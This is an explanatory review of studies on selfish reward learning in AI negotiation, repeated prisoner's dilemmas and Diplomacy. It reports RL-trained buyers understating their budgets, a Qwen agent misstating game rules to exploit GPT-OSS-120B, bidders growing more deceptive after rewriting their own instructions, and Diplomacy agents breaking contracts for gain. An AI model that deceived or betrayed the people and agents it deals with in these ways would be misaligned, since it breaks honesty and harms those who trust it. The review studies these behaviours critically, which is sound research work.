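In the third phase, refusals taught the selfish buyer to concede, as Chawla and colleagues had found with a stubborn training partner. But the buyer conceded only until it found a way to demand more without losing the deal. By the end, it captured 84% of the available surplus when it reached a deal, up from 24% before training. Its average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model that had not been trained for this game. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41, still more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller.

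Liu and colleagues credit the fourth phase to "sophisticated" persuasion. They did not measure honesty, but their example negotiation includes a false claim. The product was a bottle of cologne listed at $70, the buyer's budget was $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24.

| | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 50, then 56 | 10, then 25, then 30 |
| Statement about its limit | 56 is its "max budget" | At 30, "I can go no higher" |
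| Final price | 56 | 30 |
| Share of surplus | 0% | 79% |

The untrained buyer stated its true limit and lost the entire surplus. The trained buyer understated its limit by 26 dollars. In its private notes for the same turn, it had written that 35 dollars was still within its budget of 56, so it had not misunderstood its budget. It also called its bid of 30 "a strong pressure point" in those notes. The seller reasoned that the buyer had "capped" its offer and accepted. The exchange therefore provides some evidence of deception at each of the three levels: a false statement, a listener who took it into account, and a speaker whose notes contradict it.

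One transcript can't show that RL made such claims more common. The buyer opened by saying it was "really tight on budget", which closely follows a sample reply in its instructions, so the researchers had supplied that part of the pitch. The seller, which had received no RL, also misstated its limit when it said it couldn't go below 30 dollars. Most importantly, nobody tested whether the words affected the price. The buyer might have got the same price by submitting the same three bids in silence. Liu and colleagues infer persuasion partly from longer conversations in the fourth phase. But in their own breakdown, when a deal was possible, conversations in that phase were shorter than they had been around step 20.

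### Sellers with more than a price to trade

A contract with several terms, like a pool of different items, can allow trades that benefit both sides. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) used contracts with 7 to 10 terms. On some terms, such as price, one side's gain was the other's loss, while others allowed such trades. Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, as sellers. Each seller's reward was its own utility, scaled from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, or −0.3 if there was no deal. Formatting errors and delay reduced the reward slightly.

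The sellers trained against two fixed OpenAI models. Tabacof and Joglekar then tested them in 1,152 negotiations with two unfamiliar buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. When all four sellers used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment), RL improved the smallest seller's average score by only 0.001 and the largest seller's by 0.078. With triple the learning rate and about half as many steps, the smallest seller gained 0.037.

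The source of the gains matters more for the question of cooperation. The table covers the two larger sellers in negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training.

| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Joint change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | Standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion | Standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12 billion | Tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
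| 31 billion | Tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the standard rate, about nine tenths of what these sellers gained came out of the buyer's share. At the tripled rate, about half did, and the rest came from contracts worth more to the two sides together. In both cases, the reward depended only on the seller's own gain. The seller with 4.5 billion parameters gained 0.024 at the standard rate with no measurable loss to the buyer. Such a reward can therefore increase joint welfare when the contract allows it, but it gives the seller no reason to prefer those gains to gains at the buyer's expense. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

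They also raised the smallest seller's learning rate tenfold. This seller, which had trained only against GPT models, scored 0.112 more than its base model against GPT-5.6-Terra but no better against Claude Sonnet 5. In the negotiations that failed, it repeated much the same refusal to concede on all twelve of its turns. It had apparently learned what worked on one family of buyers. The same weakness made agents trained against an agreeable partner fail with people in Deal or No Deal.

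### Adaptation without training

Agents can also adapt while their parameters stay fixed, by keeping notes on what worked. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts and then rewrite their own instructions. They report that the models tended to become more deceptive as they improved. The agents did respond to winning and losing, but their weights never changed, so this is not RL as defined here.

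In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders try to persuade a client, played by GPT-4o. The client sees only their public statements, while a second copy of GPT-4o checks every statement against the bidders' private profiles. In one scenario, the client wants a website for at most 5,000 dollars within 14 days. One bidder needs 21 days, and the other charges at least 6,500 dollars, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. After one session of up to five rounds, a bidder reflects on the result and revises its instructions once.

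Even when their instructions didn't mention deception, the six models already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. After the revision, they did so in 90% to 98%. The share of turns with a false claim rose more, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5, whose win rate rose from 6% to 48%. The starting win rates are puzzling because they were 12% or lower for both bidders, even though the client had instructions to name one of them as the winner. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better lies.

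Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term for behaviour that persists in a population because no rare alternative does better against it. A single revision can't demonstrate that. They also compared bidders told to reflect freely with others steered towards honesty or deception, but all of these bidders were allowed to misrepresent themselves. Two of the three models steered towards honesty made over five deceptive claims per session, more than the roughly 3.7 made by bidders that reflected freely, though they made them in fewer turns. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract.

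The study is stronger on measurement. Two people independently reviewed 50 sessions, and their judgements of which turns were deceptive agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Miceli-Barone and colleagues report no such check of their judge. The bidders that reflected freely could identify all of their own deceptive statements afterwards, so the statements were unlikely to be simple errors. A model can evidently become more deceptive in use without further training, so an honesty test of its weights alone would not detect the change.

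## Repeated dilemmas: when selfish learners defect and when they cooperate

In the price-bargaining experiments, buyer and seller never met again, so neither could punish the other for a lie or a greedy demand. Repetition makes punishment possible and gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. But agents that learn only from their own rewards usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though both would earn more by cooperating. Two recent experiments avoided mutual defection while still rewarding each agent only for its own points. Piche and colleagues changed the formula that updates the agents, and Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, changed the mix of co-players.

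### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

Suppose that a co-player cooperates with probability p in every round, whatever the learner does. With the payoffs used earlier (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other), the learner's average points per round are:

- cooperating: 3p
- defecting: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defecting earns the learner 1 + p more points than cooperating, which is always at least 1. Giving future rewards more weight doesn't change this, because the learner's move has no effect on later rounds.

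A co-player that punishes defection changes the calculation. Grim trigger, one of the fixed opponents in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), cooperates until the learner defects once and then defects forever. With a discount factor of γ, a learner that always cooperates earns

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)

A learner that defects earns 5 points in the first round and at most 1 in every later round:

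5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/2. At γ = 0.5 both policies are worth 6 points, and at γ = 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14.

Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once its co-player does, so a learner loses less by defecting against it. A learner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round, when it cooperates while the co-player retaliates. After that, both cooperate again. Defecting is therefore unprofitable only if 3γ ≥ 2, so the threshold for tit-for-tat is 2/3.

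These calculations assume that the game has no known last round. If the players know which round is last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both should defect. The threat of punishment then disappears from the round before, and so on back to the start. The experiments below used fixed lengths of 10 or 100 rounds, but Piche and colleagues saw no difference between training with fixed and random lengths.

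### Why learners miss cooperation

Two patient players who both use tit-for-tat are in a Nash equilibrium, but so are two players who always defect, because cooperating with a constant defector only loses points. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how they learn.

Sandholm and Crites's early study, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. All the learners learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat player. They had difficulty against another learner, whose behaviour kept changing and which had no built-in tendency to cooperate. Learners that remembered more past rounds and explored for longer did best.

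Early training helps explain the difficulty. If both learners start by choosing at random, neither reacts to the other's moves. Defecting is then worth 1.5 points more than cooperating, so the first updates push both learners towards defection.

Cooperation would benefit the learner only if its co-player already reciprocated strongly. If the learner keeps choosing at random, a co-player's cooperation in the next round is worth 3.5 points to it on average. Let q be how much more likely the co-player is to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating then benefits the learner only if 3.5γq is greater than 1.5. Even with γ at 0.96, q has to exceed 45 percentage points. But q starts near zero, and a learner gains nothing by reciprocating until its co-player responds.

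Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found this collapse with policy gradients and a discount factor of 0.96. Each player's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. Over 50 training runs, naive learners averaged −1.98 points a round, almost exactly the score for constant mutual defection. The researchers calculated each update exactly, so noisy experience can't explain the failure.

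Naive learners don't always defect, however. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* studies agents that usually choose the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes act at random, and reports that fluctuations in their learning promote cooperation.

### Taking the co-player's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues introduced opponent shaping with learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). A naive learner updates its policy based on the co-player's current one, while a LOLA learner also predicts the co-player's next update and accounts for how its own policy would affect that update.

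Let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' expected returns, and let ∇₁ and ∇₂ give the directions in which changes to the first and second player's parameters raise a quantity. The first player's update is

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ and η are step sizes. The part before the plus sign is the naive update. In the added part, ∇₂V₁ describes how changes in the co-player's policy would affect the learner's return. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner benefits if the co-player cooperates more. The other factor, ∇₁∇₂V₂, describes how the learner's policy alters the direction in which the co-player's own reward pushes it. Together they favour changes that make cooperation more profitable for the co-player, such as answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The learner still cares only about its own return.

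| Pair of learners | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A selfish player does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its co-player uses. Against a naive learner, it earns −1.28 instead of −1.99, and against a LOLA learner, −1.04 instead of −1.54. Foerster and colleagues also tried a learner that expected its co-player to use LOLA, but it did no better than LOLA itself.

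"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" reports that LOLA players followed tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for naive players. The 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated throughout, because the naive players' average score would then have been much higher than −1.98.

In the game Coins, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to the co-player's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate its policy from its behaviour. Naive agents took any coin they could reach.

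LOLA also assumes that the co-player is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent acts as if it can shape the other without being shaped in return. A more practical obstacle for language models is that the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

### Language models trained on their own points

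Language models have already learned about cooperation from human text, which might protect them from this collapse. Piche and colleagues tested this idea with the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing goods, each lasting 10 rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the moves were renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. According to *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, larger models cooperated almost every time when the moves were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but played a noisy mixture of the two moves when the labels were "Circle" and "Square". Some of their apparent cooperativeness therefore depended on the labels rather than the payoffs.

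The second game, Split No-Comm, is the division of hats, books and balls mentioned earlier, in which the players know each other's values. Every item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each player, and the players make their claims without talking first. If the claims exceed the supply, the same proportional rule applies as in the third game, the rock-paper-scissors game Trust-and-Split.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by naive multi-agent RL, rewarding each agent for its own points. Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all started above the score for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly scored better than greedy players before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, agents learned to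 claim all of every item, including items worth ten times as much to the other player.

### Honest in self-play, misleading against GPT-OSS-120B

The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split probably stayed honest because lying would not have earned them a larger share. Each agent claimed all the coins whatever it heard, so RL did not reward the model for abandoning its habit of answering truthfully.

Lying can work against a co-player that concedes to someone with a better hand. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by misstating the rules. For example, when Qwen had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, Qwen claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer.

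| Who takes all ten coins | Qwen agent, with scissors | GPT-OSS-120B, with rock |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, after an honest exchange | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen agent, if the lie fully succeeds | 10 | 0 |

The lie would gain the agent 10 points and cost its partner 100.

In a printed example, GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false claim. Its private reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was deceiving it. The example is good evidence that the agent made a false statement and some evidence that GPT-OSS-120B believed it, but Piche and colleagues did not test whether the agent intended to mislead. They also don't report how often it lied or how much it would have won with truthful messages and equally greedy claims. They found similar exploitation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, after about 150 training steps, but in only one run.

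The comparison with self-play is still informative because only the co-player had changed, while the reward and the training method were the same. As in Taikun, misleading messages appeared when the agent faced a listener who acted on them.

### Advantage Alignment

To prevent the collapse into greed, Piche and colleagues adapted a form of opponent shaping called Advantage Alignment, which is cheap enough for language models. Ordinary policy-gradient training relies on the agent's own advantage, meaning how much better or worse than usual it does after an action. Advantage Alignment replaces it with

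C(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

where the sum runs over all steps k before t.

- A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage from its current action. With this term alone, the method is naive multi-agent RL.
- A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage at the same step. It is positive if the co-player does better than usual.
- The sum describes how well the agent has been doing so far, with recent steps counting most.
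- β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor.

The sum determines how the co-player's gains affect the agent's learning. Actions that help the co-player become more likely if the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the co-player become more likely if the agent has been doing badly.

Suppose that β is 1, γ is 0.9 and there has been one earlier step. A generous action would now give the agent 1 point less than its usual result and the co-player 2 points more. If the agent's advantage in the earlier step was 2, then C = −1 + 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2) = 2.24, so the generous action becomes more likely even though it lowers the agent's own result. If the earlier advantage was −2, C is −4.24 and the action becomes less likely. The agent's behaviour resembles tit-for-tat, even though nobody programmed that rule.

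The formula is derived from a selfish objective. The derivation assumes that a co-player is more likely to choose an action the higher the return it expects, and works out how an agent should behave to influence those choices. A prosocial reward, by contrast, counts the co-player's gains positively whatever the co-player has done. One such reward, the sum of both players' points, produced the Trust-and-Split cooperators that defectors easily exploited.

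If β is too large, agents can end up damaging their own results to increase the added term, which is also positive when the agent has been doing badly and the co-player is doing badly too. Piche and colleagues therefore chose the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play.

### How robust the cooperation was

The Trust-and-Split scores appear in the earlier cross-play table. In Split No-Comm, the agents averaged the following points per round.

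| First and second player | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Defector and defector | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Opponent-shaping agent and defector | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Opponent-shaping agent and cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Two opponent-shaping agents | 109.8 | 109.8 |

A partner of the opponent-shaping agent earned 102.7 points by cooperating and 86.5 by defecting. In Trust-and-Split, a partner earned 37.1 by cooperating and 30.0 by defecting. This incentive helps explain why a new selfish learner, trained against frozen opponent-shaping agents, ended up cooperating with them.

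In Trust-and-Split, the agents also learned to claim nearly all the coins when they had the winning hand and very few when they had the losing one. Each agent saw only its own hand before making a claim, so their messages must have carried useful information. Lying was risky because the game revealed both hands after every round and a deceived partner could retaliate. Piche and colleagues did not count lies, but these conditions gave selfish agents a reason to be honest that one-off price bargaining did not.

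These results depended on several parts of the training. The next table shows average points in self-play over three runs with one part removed at a time.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No games against past versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between matched games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

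Without the alignment term, agents became greedy in all three games. In Split No-Comm, they also became greedy unless they played against past versions of themselves. Trust-and-Split required comparing matched games, which shared the same random events, because an agent's score depends heavily on the hands it receives and matching removes much of that luck.

Even the full method failed in 2 of 8 runs in each of the two division games, with the agents ending at or near the greedy score. Piche and colleagues describe this as typical of the instability of multi-agent RL. They also report that, in the failed runs, the probabilities recorded when the model generated its text no longer matched those used to update it. The model then began to produce malformed replies. The failures may therefore be due more to the training software than to the incentives in the games.

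The failed runs also affect the averages. Two opponent-shaping agents playing each other in Trust-and-Split averaged 41.6 points each, but if two of the eight runs stayed at the greedy score of 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. The agents also appeared to exploit cooperators, scoring 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1, but this gap may come mostly from the same two runs. If the agents in those runs treated cooperators as an ordinary defector would, the agents in the other six earned about 43 points and their partners about 44. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation still leaves a gap of roughly 131 to 114, so the successful agents probably did exploit cooperators there.

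Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other games. It is also uncertain how well Advantage Alignment transfers to other models, because all the successful agents came from the Qwen 2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps.

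### Selfish learners in a mixed pool

Weis and colleagues, at Google, got learners to cooperate without a special update formula. The learners played half their games against each other and half against fixed policies. Each fixed policy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, as in Foerster and colleagues' experiments, but drawn at random. The learners received no information about which kind of co-player they faced.

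Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already trained strategies against a varied set of more than 170 opponents, and those strategies won standard tournaments. They used evolutionary and swarm search, not RL as defined here. Weis and colleagues wanted to know whether varied opponents would also make selfish learners cooperate with each other.

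The game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. These are Foerster and colleagues' payoffs with 2 points added to each. The learners were small neural networks that kept a summary of the game so far, so they could change their behaviour during a game without changing their parameters.

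Weis and colleagues trained the learners in two ways. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a learned baseline. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next move, outcome and reward, and then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead. If p(a | x) is the network's predicted probability of action a after history x, and Q(x, a) is the average simulated return, the agent chooses a with a probability proportional to

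p(a | x) · exp(βQ(x, a))

β controls how strongly the simulations influence the choice. The agent plays a batch of games this way, and the network then trains on those games and all earlier ones. PPI agents started with a network already trained to predict 200,000 games between random fixed policies. With both methods, learners in the mixed pool came to cooperate with each other.

### From extortion to cooperation

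The proposed explanation relies on extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter cooperates just often enough that its co-player earns more by cooperating, but keeps most of the gains for itself. The following is one such policy for the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1.

| What happened in the last round | Extorter's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
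| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the right choice of the four probabilities forces a linear relation between the players' long-run scores. In this case, the extorter's gain above the mutual-defection score of 1 is always three times its co-player's.

| Co-player's policy | Co-player's average | Extorter's average |
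|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chooses at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A co-player that learns from its own score therefore moves towards full cooperation, but ends up with much less than the 3 points it would earn with a fair partner.

Two fixed copies of this extorter would defect against each other forever, since they can't both gain three times as much as the other unless both gain nothing. But if they can learn, each can improve its score by cooperating more. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this incentive explains why opponent-shaping agents learn to cooperate. In their account, the agents first learn to extort naive learners, which keeps them from settling into mutual defection. When they meet each other, their attempts at extortion push both towards cooperation.

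Weis and colleagues argue that the same agent can behave like a naive learner when it adapts to a co-player within a game, and can learn to extort through slower changes to its parameters. They tested the steps separately.

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed policies. It learned to work out how a co-player was behaving and to switch to a best response during the game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by taking advantage of its tendency to adapt.
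3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during games, and the parameter updates then reinforced this change.

The evidence for the steps is stronger for PPI than for A2C. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation, but its play was irregular and looked more like a complicated trick than regular extortion. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 points. When two A2C extorters trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

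In the full pool, learners showed some of the same behaviour partway through training. They began a game by trying to extort each other and then cooperated more. They defected frequently against fixed policies that did not resemble tit-for-tat. Their cooperation therefore depended on how the co-player reacted, and they kept exploiting co-players that didn't retaliate.

Weis and colleagues also made two changes to the pool, each of which led to mutual defection. In one version, they told the learners whom they were facing, including the exact probabilities of any fixed policy. The learners no longer had to infer this from their co-player's behaviour, so they had less reason to develop the adaptability that makes extortion possible. In the other version, they removed the fixed policies and let the learners train only with each other. For PPI, this version also prepared the network on random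 moves instead of the original games, so the missing co-players may not account for the whole difference, but the A2C agents, which had no such preparation, also defected.

### Whether this is reinforcement learning alone

Both experiments used selfish rewards, but naive self-play would have led to defection. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) draws a similar lesson from LOLA, that self-interested agents can reach the best joint outcome in the repeated prisoner's dilemma "with the appropriate learning rule", though someone has to choose that rule.

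Advantage Alignment is the larger addition. Its training requires information about how well the co-player is doing, which two competing companies would be unlikely to share, though the finished agent doesn't need it. A selfish developer might still have reason to use the method, depending on what other developers do. In Trust-and-Split, an agent with a greedy partner earns 27.5 points if it is greedy too and 26.2 if it uses opponent shaping. If the partner uses opponent shaping, the agent earns 30.0 by being greedy and 41.6 by using opponent shaping. Each developer does best by matching the other, so they could all keep training greedy agents even though all would gain from switching together.

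The A2C agents of Weis and colleagues come closer to learning from selfish reward alone. They started without human data, used a standard update and had no access to their co-players' rewards or parameters. The designers chose the pool of partners but did not fill it with cooperative or retaliating ones. The fixed policies used random probabilities, so on average they were no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Choosing such a pool is a much weaker intervention than adding a prosocial reward or a hand-written tit-for-tat partner.

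Having some variety among opponents is not enough, though. When Piche and colleagues removed the alignment term, their agents still became greedy despite playing half their games against past versions of themselves. Those past versions may have been too similar to teach the agents to adapt. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to large language models, which already adapt to what they read and learn from varied data. But their evidence comes from small networks in a two-player game with two moves, where players cannot make promises or lie. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) takes a different route to cooperation. It gives an agent a model of how the other player will respond to its actions, while the agent still learns only from its own reward.

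## Agreements in Diplomacy: breaking them and punishing the breach

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile, but the players in those experiments could not make promises. Diplomacy players promise each other peace and support before every move, but the rules don't require them to keep these promises. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied agreements between AI agents under these conditions. Agents that broke agreements whenever it looked advantageous won two or three times as often as agents that always kept them. Once most of the other players punished broken agreements, the agreement-breakers won less often than the punishers.

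Researchers at DeepMind used RL only to train these agents to play the board game. They hand-coded the rules for making, breaking and punishing agreements. Their experiments can therefore show when keeping a promise benefits an agent, but they are much weaker evidence about whether RL would lead agents to keep promises or punish agents that break them.

Earlier work on Diplomacy programs often left out broken promises. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes an entry for a 2017 negotiation competition. The competition's software carried out every deal a program had accepted, so no program could break one.

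### A trained player with hand-written negotiation

The agents began as an existing program for no-press Diplomacy. Its policy network first learned to imitate human games, then improved over repeated rounds of RL. In each round, the program searched for better orders than the network would have given, played many games with them and trained a new network on those games. A second network learned to estimate each player's chance of winning from the board position. Kramár and colleagues froze both networks before the experiments.

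To choose its orders, an agent samples several candidates from its policy, along with likely orders for the other players. It scores each candidate a by the average result:

Q(a) = (1/M) Σ Vᵢ(T(s, a, bₘ))

Here, s is the current position, bₘ is one of M samples of the other players' orders, and T gives the position after all the orders take effect. Vᵢ is the estimated chance that player i will win from that position. The agent gives the orders with the highest score.

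This search simulates only one turn, so the agent relies entirely on V to estimate what happens after that. The network behind V learned from games without negotiation, in which no player could lose a partner's trust. The agent's estimates therefore leave out the harm that breaking a promise may do to it later.

### Contracts on the board

A contract restricts what two players may do on the next turn. It is a pair (R₁, R₂), where R₁ contains the orders the first player may give and R₂ those the second may give. A player who gives any other order breaks the contract. An agent that keeps a contract sets the probability of every forbidden order to zero, rescales the rest and then searches as usual.

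Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, give an example of an agreement between two players on a map of France. Red promises not to move its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy and to move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles, but may use its other units as it likes. Green promises to move its unit in Brest to Gascony.

The agents negotiated under one of two protocols. In the first, each pair of players could agree only to a standard peace contract. It forbids each player to move into a province that the other occupies, to enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or to help anyone else do so. If Green owned the supply centre in Marseilles, for example, the contract would forbid Red to move there from Piedmont. The contract takes effect if both players propose it, and an agent proposes it if its simulated chance of winning is higher with the contract than without.

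The second protocol, Propose-Choose, allows more precise cooperation. Each player may offer every other player one contract that lists exact orders for all of both players' units. Each player then chooses one of the contracts it has offered or received, and two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract. A player who receives a greedy offer is likely to choose a better one from someone else.

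The agents rank these contracts by the product of the two sides' gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose Red and Green would each have a 14% chance of winning without a contract.

| Contract | Red's chance | Green's chance | Score | Score if Red can get 16% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 20% | 15% | 6 × 1 = 6 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Balanced | 17% | 17% | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

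The balanced contract scores higher at first, but the lopsided one would score higher if Red could reach 16% through a deal with a third player. The agents estimate such alternatives by simulating the deals that other pairs might make. They consider a partner's gain because the partner has to agree. The researchers built in this way of bargaining, and the agents did not discover it through training.

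### When contracts bind

Kramár and colleagues first made contracts binding and mixed negotiating agents with silent ones in seven-player games. Both kinds used the same networks and search, so any difference came from negotiation. Over 10,000 games for each mixture, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game. At the higher ratio, a lone silent agent facing six negotiators would win about 6% of games if every game had a single winner, compared with 14% for each of seven equal players.

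These agents cooperated because each expected to gain from it, but they had no opportunity to be dishonest. In the next experiments, agents could sign a contract and then ignore it.

### Agents that break contracts

The study compares six kinds of negotiating agent. They all propose and accept contracts in the same way but differ in what they do afterwards.

| Agent | Behaviour after signing |
|---|---|
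| Baseline Negotiator | Always keeps its contracts |
| Simple Deviator | Chooses orders as if it had signed nothing |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks a contract whenever it expects to gain by doing so |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps its contracts, but signs nothing more with a player that has broken one with it |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps its contracts, but works against a player that has broken one with it |
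| Learned Deviator | Keeps its contracts until breaking one looks both profitable and safe |

The Simple Deviator benefits because its partner follows the contract's restrictions while the Deviator ignores them. The Conditional Deviator also uses the contract to predict its partner's next move. In the example, it would simulate the next turn assuming that Green's unit moves to Gascony. Suppose the best orders that respect the contract then give Red a 17% chance of winning, but breaking it by moving from Ruhr to Burgundy gives Red an 18% chance. The Conditional Deviator would make that move.

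Both kinds of deviator did better than Baseline Negotiators. According to the paper's introduction, deviators using simple algorithms won almost three times as often as faithful agents. In the detailed results, however, only the Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often, while the Simple Deviators had a smaller but still significant advantage.

Whether these agents deceived anyone depends on the definition of deception. A faithful partner plans its orders assuming the contract will hold, so by the behavioural test described earlier it has a false belief, and the Conditional Deviator profits from it. But each deviator negotiates exactly as a faithful agent would and considers breaking the contract only when it chooses its orders, which is closer to betrayal than to premeditated deception.

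### Agents that punish

Binary Negotiators and Sanctioning Agents both respond to a breach for the rest of the game, much as grim trigger does in the prisoner's dilemma. Only the victim of the breach responds. A Binary Negotiator ignores the offender's proposals and makes none of its own. A Sanctioning Agent i changes what it is trying to achieve and chooses the orders that maximise

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vⱼ is the offender's chance of winning. The researchers set α to 1, so that lowering the offender's chance by one percentage point counts as much as raising the agent's own by one.

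Suppose one set of orders would leave the victim with a 16% chance of winning and the offender with 20%, while another would leave them with 14% and 10%. The first scores −4 and the second 4, so the Sanctioning Agent chooses the second, giving up 2 percentage points of its own chance of winning to lower the offender's by 10.

Kramár and colleagues tested both responses against Conditional Deviators. Refusing further contracts greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, although they could still have one when there were few Binary Negotiators. Active punishment worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent did. Sanctioning Agents still benefited from negotiating with each other, because they behaved exactly like Baseline Negotiators until an agent broke a contract.

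This was an easy test for the punishers because Conditional Deviators did not account for punishment. They broke contracts for tiny gains early in the game and then faced a growing number of enemies. A deviator that could choose when to break a contract would be harder to deter.

### A deviator that waits

The Learned Deviator uses two measurements to decide when to break a contract. The first, φ, is the gain in its estimated chance of winning from the best forbidden orders over the best permitted ones. The second, ψ, is a measure of how much it has to fear from retaliation:

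ψ = min(Vⱼ, 1 − Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

Here i is the deviator and j is its strongest contract partner, with both chances estimated after the breach. Suppose Red breaks a contract with Green. If Red has a 20% chance and Green 30%, ψ is 30%, and Red has a lot to fear. If Red has 60% and Green 5%, ψ is 5%, because Green is too weak to do much damage. ψ is also 5% if Red has 60% and Green 35%. Green is then the only serious rival left and would be fighting Red anyway, so Red loses little by provoking it.

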